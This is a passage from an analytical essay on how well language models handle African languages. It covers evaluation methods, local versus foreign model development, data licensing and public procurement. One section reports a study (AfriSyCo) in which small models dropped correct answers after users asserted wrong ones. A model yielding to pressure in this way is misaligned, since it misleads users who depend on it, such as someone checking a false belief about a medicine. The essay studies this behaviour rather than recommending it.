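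Open-ended answers are a better test of that, but having native speakers grade them is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use another language model instead. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of grader. They trained two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, to teach ten African languages to English speakers, using dialogues that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from dictionary entries. Native speakers checked 100 samples of the generated text in each language and found the quality acceptable. They judged how well the text followed the learner's request, how complete it was as teaching, how accurate its language and culture were, and how natural it sounded. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then graded the trained tutors on the same four criteria.

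The human graders and GPT-5.2 graded different material, so their scores do not show whether GPT-5.2 would grade an explanation of a Tigrinya word as a Tigrinya speaker would. Belay and colleagues chose GPT-5.2 partly because GPT models do well on AfroBench, but a good score for answering questions does not prove that a model can grade well.

Their automatic measures ranked the two tutors in opposite order. GPT-5.2 gave the trained Llama model 69.9 out of 100 and the trained Gemma model 65.9. A second score, chrF++, counts the short sequences of characters and words that an answer shares with a reference answer, and it put Gemma ahead by 35.9 to 30.0. The two scores measure different things, and a grader who speaks the language would have to judge which one tracks good teaching. The tutors also explain things in English, so grading them was probably easier for GPT-5.2 than judging a page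 of isiZulu prose would be.

### Users who cannot see the errors

Faulty tests matter to ordinary users because a company may release a service that did well in English, and people may then trust it just as much in their own language. Marivate told Ndede that without an active local ecosystem working on these languages, it is more likely that "people are going to have really bad experiences". He gave no example of this happening.

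AfroBench's scores are strong evidence of a drop in quality, but the evidence that users fail to notice it is much weaker. Many speakers of African languages also use English and could compare answers in both languages, and they might become more careful after seeing a few absurd ones. The risk is greatest for people who cannot check an answer in English.

Some users will test a doubtful answer by questioning it. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) studied how models respond. They gave seven fairly small open-weight models 100 questions in Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba from AfriMMLU, the multiple-choice test that Lundin and colleagues used. In the 1,415 cases where a model's first answer was right, they sent follow-up messages that named a wrong answer.

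In one experiment, the follow-ups were in the African language and continued for three turns. Models chose the wrong answer at least once in 67.8% of cases when the follow-ups stated that it was correct, and in 38.6% when they said only that an earlier answer had suggested it and asked the model to verify it.

In another, the questions stayed in the African language but the follow-up was a single message partly in English. Awuni and colleagues varied how firmly it put the wrong answer and whether it asked the model to check. The table gives the share of cases in which models switched to the wrong answer:

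| How the message presented the wrong answer | No request to check | Request to check |
|---|---|---|
| As a possible answer | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| As the correct answer | 74.7% | 67.0% |

A request to check halved how often the models switched answers when the message only suggested the wrong answer, but did little when the message stated it as fact. Someone who firmly believes something false about a medicine and asks one of these models to confirm it would therefore have little protection.

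Many of the models' correct first answers must have been lucky guesses. Seven models answered 100 questions in each of six languages and got about a third of the 4,200 attempts right, while blind guessing among four options would give a quarter. Because a model is likely to switch from a guessed answer more easily, Awuni and colleagues asked the questions again with the options in a different order and looked only at the 611 cases that were still right. Firm wording raised switching by 34.8 percentage points in those cases, compared with 30.4 in the full set, so guessing alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

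The results also varied greatly with the wording. For Qwen 3, one paraphrase in Twi cut the rate of switching from 70.8% to 4.2%. Before the native-language experiment, native speakers of each language reviewed its message templates twice. The reviewers agreed on whether to accept or revise 29 of the 36 templates, but on only two of the six in Yoruba. This supports Marivate's demand that speakers help to design tests, and suggests that one speaker per language is not enough.

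*AfriSyCo* only partly supports his warning. It tested six languages, none of them English, so its results do not show that these models give in more easily in African languages. Researchers have found the same tendency in English. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and no real users took part.

Neither Marivate's interview nor any of these studies documents an African user who came to harm because a model worked worse in their language. The harm is inferred from low scores and from people's tendency to trust fluent text. The inference is reasonable, but the claim that users cannot see the errors makes it hard to refute. Researchers could test it directly by giving bilingual people the same tasks in both languages, asking how confident they were in each answer, and checking whether their confidence fell along with accuracy. Azime and colleagues add that most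 safety research has focused on English, so safeguards against harmful output may also be weaker in African languages.

People are already using models in languages for which no public test exists. More than a million people in Namibia and Angola speak Oshiwambo, a group of closely related dialects. Küpers found that Google Translate, DeepL and Microsoft Translator do not offer it, while Claude, GPT and Gemini all produce plausible Oshiwambo on request (*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, 2026). Küpers works on Ongiini AI, a WhatsApp assistant for Namibians, and found no benchmark that measured the quality of such output.

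Küpers plans a test of 600 English items, translated by native speakers into the two standard written dialects. About 30% of the items paraphrase questions that people sent to the assistant, so they reflect local needs even though the test is translated. Two translators will independently translate 30 of the items, and Küpers will publish both versions to show how much competent speakers differ. He planned to release the first version of the test in the last quarter of 2026.

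## Whether to build models locally or rely on global companies

African governments and firms can respond to weak models by building their own or by relying on OpenAI, Google and Meta to improve theirs. Marivate favours building, partly because people learn from it. He told Ndede that a continent with its own research and development can anticipate technological change instead of just reacting to it. Engineers who have trained a Setswana model know what data it took and where it fails, so they can better judge foreign companies' products.

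Marivate also thinks small models can be good enough. In an undated article for Treeshake, he advises African leaders to back "smaller, resource-efficient models" and not to compete with billion-dollar systems. A bank sorting complaints written in Sesotho, for example, doesn't need a model that can also write software.

Even a good small model needs customers. Ndede reports Marivate's view that a lasting industry can emerge only if governments and companies buy local technology instead of importing or reselling foreign systems, as they often do now. A young firm can't match the prices of a company that sells worldwide, but public contracts would give it time to improve. Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI and would benefit from such contracts, though economists have long made the same argument for young industries in general.

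The argument for relying on global companies is their scale. When OpenAI trains a new model, better reasoning and broader knowledge carry over to many languages at once, and customers worldwide share the cost. African laboratories have far fewer resources. The University of Cape Town, for example, trained a model for South Africa's languages on four processors in 27 hours. If each new GPT or Gemini does better in isiZulu and Hausa anyway, a local model may be out of date within a year. The money might then be better spent on text and tests that every developer could use. Most African languages are also unlikely to get a laboratory of their own, whereas global models may learn some of them without a deliberate effort, as Claude, GPT and Gemini have with Oshiwambo.

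### Pula against GPT-4o

Lelapa AI's comparison of February 2023 is now out of date. In it, Abbott and colleagues tested translation into isiZulu, and GPT-3.5 scored almost zero while M2M100 scored 21.2. By 2026, GPT-5.4 translated scientific text into isiZulu about as well as the best specialised program in a test that Marivate co-authored.

A stronger result for a local model concerns Setswana, which five to ten million people speak. *Pula* (Brown and Marivate, 2024) describes four models with 1, 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Brown and Marivate started from foreign open-weight models: Meta's Llama 3.2 for the two smallest, Llama 3.1 for the 8-billion version, and Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, for the largest. They then trained these models further on Setswana and English. To save computing power, they left most of the original parameters unchanged and trained a much smaller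 set of added ones, a method called LoRA.

Much of the work on Pula went into finding text. Brown and Marivate gathered 74 million tokens of Setswana from 33 sources, including school exams, laws, rare books and children's stories. They had very few conversations and instructions written by Setswana speakers, so they used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and other models to translate English ones. They also used GPT-4o to write 7,860 new texts. They therefore trained Pula partly on Setswana produced by the commercial models it later competed with.

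Brown and Marivate tested translation between English and Setswana on three sets of texts and averaged two measures of overlap with human translations. Pula 14B scored 33.1 and Pula 8B 32.2, ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro (30.7) and GPT-4o (30.6). Most of that lead comes from one set, Lego-MT, on which every system did badly. Without it, Gemini comes first with 40.5, followed by Pula 14B with 39.8, and Pula 8B and GPT-4o tie at 39.1. Pula 14B scored higher than GPT-4o on all three sets when translating into Setswana, but GPT-4o scored higher on two of them when translating into English. Matching GPT-4o with a model that a university can run itself is a considerable achievement.

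For reasoning, Brown and Marivate used an existing reading test and made two new benchmarks by machine translation. GPT-4o translated a set of multiple-choice exam questions into Setswana, and Gemini 1.5 Pro translated a set of school arithmetic problems. Brown and Marivate warn that some questions may have become wrong or unanswerable in the process. The table gives scores out of 100 in Setswana:

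| Model | Reading | Exam questions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 | 27.7 | 6.6 |
| Pula 8B | 51.2 | 38.7 | 43.3 |
| Pula 14B | 66.0 | 46.2 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 56.3 | 72.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.8 | 60.3 | 73.8 |

The first two rows show the same model before and after its Setswana training. Its arithmetic score rose by almost 37 points in Setswana and fell by less than 5 in English. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the style of the tests, because GPT-4o and Gemini translated both the tests and some of the training text. The two commercial models still scored much higher on all three tests.

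### Small models trained from scratch

Pula started from models that were already extensively trained. Lelapa AI took the harder route with InkubaLM, training it from scratch on isiXhosa, isiZulu, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba, with some English and French. It has only 0.4 billion parameters. Tonja, Dossou and colleagues (2024) reported in *InkubaLM* that the model was the best of seven at judging whether Swahili texts were positive or negative. Marivate co-wrote the paper.

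On harder tasks InkubaLM did little better than guessing. It averaged 26.2 on AfriMMLU, where guessing gives about 25. On AfriXNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it averaged 33.5, and guessing gives about 33. Tonja and colleagues nevertheless call it a strong performer on that test. *Lugha-Llama* (2025) later reported scores between 33 and 34 in InkubaLM's five languages, and no more than 2.2 on a question-answering test that covered four of them. Lelapa AI also still relied on foreign companies to train the model from scratch. Microsoft donated computing credits, and the training ran on Google's cloud in Southeast Asia.

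*MzansiText and MzansiLM* (Lombard, Mawere and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller model from the University of Cape Town. MzansiLM has 125 million parameters and covers all eleven of South Africa's official written languages. Fine-tuned only to turn structured facts into isiXhosa sentences, it scored 20.7 on BLEU, while Aya, a model about a hundred times larger, scored 8.9. But when Lombard and colleagues trained MzansiLM on many tasks at once, its score on this task fell to zero. In few-shot reasoning tests, where a model sees only a handful of examples in its prompt, MzansiLM performed near chance, as did much larger open models.

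Marivate's advice to build small models therefore holds for a fixed job with labelled examples, such as sorting complaints or tagging names, but not yet for a general assistant, partly because there is too little text. Afrikaans and English made up 84% of MzansiLM's training tokens, while Tshivenda had fewer than 2 million. When Lombard and colleagues capped the amount of text in those two dominant languages, the results got worse.

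### Translating science in 2026

*AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2026), which also has Marivate as its last-named author, is the most detailed recent comparison of commercial and open models, and commercial models performed best. The researchers chose 230 open-access scientific papers in English, giving preference to African first authors. They had planned to translate whole papers, but professional translators reported that scientific text could take up to ten times as long as ordinary text. Science communicators instead wrote plain-language summaries of 250 to 350 words, which the translators put into Amharic, Hausa, Luganda, Northern Sotho, Yoruba and isiZulu, coining scientific terms where a language had none. The collection has 7,605 English sentences, each with six translations, and glossaries of 130 to 587 terms per language.

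Abdulmumin and colleagues kept 28 papers for testing and used most of the others to fine-tune open models. They measured translation quality mainly with SSA-COMET, a version of COMET tuned for African languages. COMET is a program trained on human ratings to score translations, and higher scores are better.

For single sentences, the commercial models and TranslateGemma saw ten sample translations in the prompt, while the researchers fine-tuned NLLB and AfriqueLlama. For whole documents, no model had fine-tuning, and the table gives the better of two scores, with one sample translation or none. All figures are averages over six languages and both directions:

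| System | Maker | Single sentences | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 68.3 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 68.0 | 48.3 |
| NLLB-1.3B | Meta | 67.3 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Google | 65.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 65.4 | 32.4 |
| AfriqueLlama-8B | researchers adapting Meta's Llama | 55.5 | 42.0 |
| TranslateGemma-12B | Google | 45.7 | 44.0 |

The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 is good evidence for relying on global companies. With ten samples, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4o in all twelve combinations of language and direction, and its score for English into Amharic rose from 52.7 to 66.6. The average score on whole documents rose by about 16 points. But without samples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored slightly lower on sentences than the older Gemini 1.5 Flash, perhaps because Flash-Lite is a lighter class of model.

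After fine-tuning, NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, scored only one point below GPT-5.4. The gap was 0.6 points for translation into African languages, the direction that matters most for readers, and the two models tied in Northern Sotho. Abdulmumin and colleagues conclude that data on the right subject matters more than model size.

Their own figures support that only in part. NLLB scored 65.9 before any fine-tuning, already ahead of GPT-4o with ten samples, and the science data added just 1.4 points. Most of its strength came from Meta's earlier training on some 200 languages. Weaker models gained far more from the same data, with AfriqueLlama rising from 37.8 to 55.5. The subject of the data also mattered. On English into Hausa, NLLB scored 61.9 without fine-tuning, 62.8 after Abdulmumin and colleagues fine-tuned it on science, and 55.7 when they used translated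 news instead.

They also warn that COMET can give high scores to fluent text that has drifted from the original. They caught this by also scoring the translations with chrF, a version of chrF++ that measures only character overlap with the human translations. With the ten-sample prompt, AfriqueLlama, AfriqueQwen and TranslateGemma kept respectable COMET scores, but their chrF scores fell sharply. Another open model, Tiny Aya Global, averaged 64.9 after fine-tuning, but Abdulmumin and colleagues distrust the figure for the same reason.

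No bilingual experts systematically graded the output, so nobody knows whether a reader would notice a difference of one point. For whole documents, the researchers also used two language models as judges, and one of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also one of the models being compared. The judges classified 77% to 80% of the commercial models' accuracy errors as mistranslated content. Abdulmumin and colleagues say such errors usually involve a specialised term, which suggests that the glossaries could help commercial models too.

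NLLB comes from Meta and AfriqueLlama builds on Meta's Llama, but the text that improved both came from African translators, so the result doesn't show that global models are better than local ones.

### Local data in foreign models

African researchers get the best results from a middle course, collecting data and writing tests locally and applying them to the strongest open-weight model. A very small amount of data can change a model's behaviour. *AfroCS-xs* (Olaleye, Oncevay and colleagues, 2025) covers code-switching, the mixing of two languages in one sentence, which is common in African conversation. GPT-4 wrote sentences about farming that mixed English with Afrikaans, isiZulu, Sesotho or Yoruba, and native speakers corrected them. The researchers, including Marivate, then fine-tuned three open-weight models on about 60 corrected sentences per language.

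They then asked the models to turn English into mixed Sesotho and English, and compared the output with 250 sentences written by a native speaker. Llama 3's chrF++ score rose from 9.7 to 36.6, past NLLB's 34.8. But copying the English input unchanged would have scored 39.1, because the mixed sentences keep so many English words. From mixed text into English, NLLB scored 76.5 and none of the fine-tuned models scored above 54.3.

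Olaleye and colleagues also added 790 sentences per language that nobody had corrected. Only one of the three models consistently improved, and the others sometimes got worse. Checked data seems to help much more than the same amount of raw machine output, which fits Marivate's insistence on involving speakers.

Adapting an existing model, the middle course, costs little, and a developer who has downloaded a model can keep running it even if its maker changes course. But the developer usually inherits the foreign tokenizer and the extra tokens that African languages need. Text also remains scarce. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) reports that researchers found about 258 million tokens of Yoruba for the training mix and had to repeat them to reach a billion, the cap they set for English. African laboratories would also depend on Meta, Google and Alibaba to keep publishing strong models. Engineers who adapt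 these models learn a lot about data and testing but little about training a large model from the start, so they get only part of the learning by building that Marivate argues for.

### Who profits from local data

If African data improves foreign models, foreign companies may earn most of the money from it. In *The Esethu Framework*, Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary open licences assume everyone can use the data equally well. In practice, a company with large data centres can do far more with free isiXhosa recordings than a local start-up can. But African researchers might not be able to afford a closed commercial licence.

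Rajab and colleagues, who include Marivate and Abbott, propose a two-part licence. Anyone may use the data for research and other non-commercial purposes. Companies need a commercial licence, and those that are not African must pay for it. A company counts as African if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. The fees can be spent only on producing more data in isiXhosa or, if the partners agree, another African language.

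Esethu builds on the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL), which Marivate wrote earlier with Chijioke Okorie and others. According to his Treeshake article, NOODL gives developing countries free use while ensuring that benefits return to communities. Rajab and colleagues mention an earlier project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in an Oshiwambo dialect, with English translations, but didn't release them because no suitable African licence existed.

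The first dataset under the Esethu licence has ten hours of isiXhosa speech from eight people, who read aloud from a government magazine. Rajab and colleagues used it to fine-tune MMS, Meta's speech recogniser, and cut the share of wrong words from 35.6% to 31.0%. They tested the model on only 40 minutes of speech from two people.

Their forecast for the dataset's growth is much less convincing. They project that licence fees could expand it from 10 hours of speech to 893 within a year, assuming that monthly income starts at 1% of the dataset's cost and grows by 20% a quarter. If the cost per hour stays the same, that income would pay for fewer than two extra hours in the first year. They don't report any actual income from fees.

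A fee could also work against isiXhosa speakers. If Google or OpenAI leaves out the data to avoid paying, its products will be worse in isiXhosa, and many people will keep using them. In his Treeshake article, Marivate himself asks data organisations to make sure that global training sets don't automatically filter out local content. His projects have taken both routes. Abdulmumin and colleagues plan to release *AfriScience-MT* openly, but acknowledge that companies may exploit it and that the translators were paid once, with no continuing share. Open release probably gets better tools to speakers sooner, while a fee gives local firms an advantage and may pay for more recording.

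### What governments should buy

Public procurement involves a similar choice. A rule that favoured African suppliers could support a local industry, as Marivate hopes, but a clinic might end up with a worse translator than it could have bought from abroad. How much worse depends on the job. In the science test, the gap was about one point for single sentences if the supplier used a fine-tuned NLLB, and about four points for whole documents with TranslateGemma. Ndede reports no public contract that has kept an African language company in business, so the benefit to local industry is as uncertain as the loss in translation quality.

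A government could reduce the risk by making every bidder, local or foreign, pass a test in the languages its citizens use, with speakers of those languages writing the questions and grading the answers. It would also have to decide what counts as local. If a model had to be trained from scratch by an African organisation, InkubaLM would qualify and Pula would not, although Pula is much more capable. A definition based on who adapts, tests and maintains the system would admit both but exclude a firm that only resells access to GPT.
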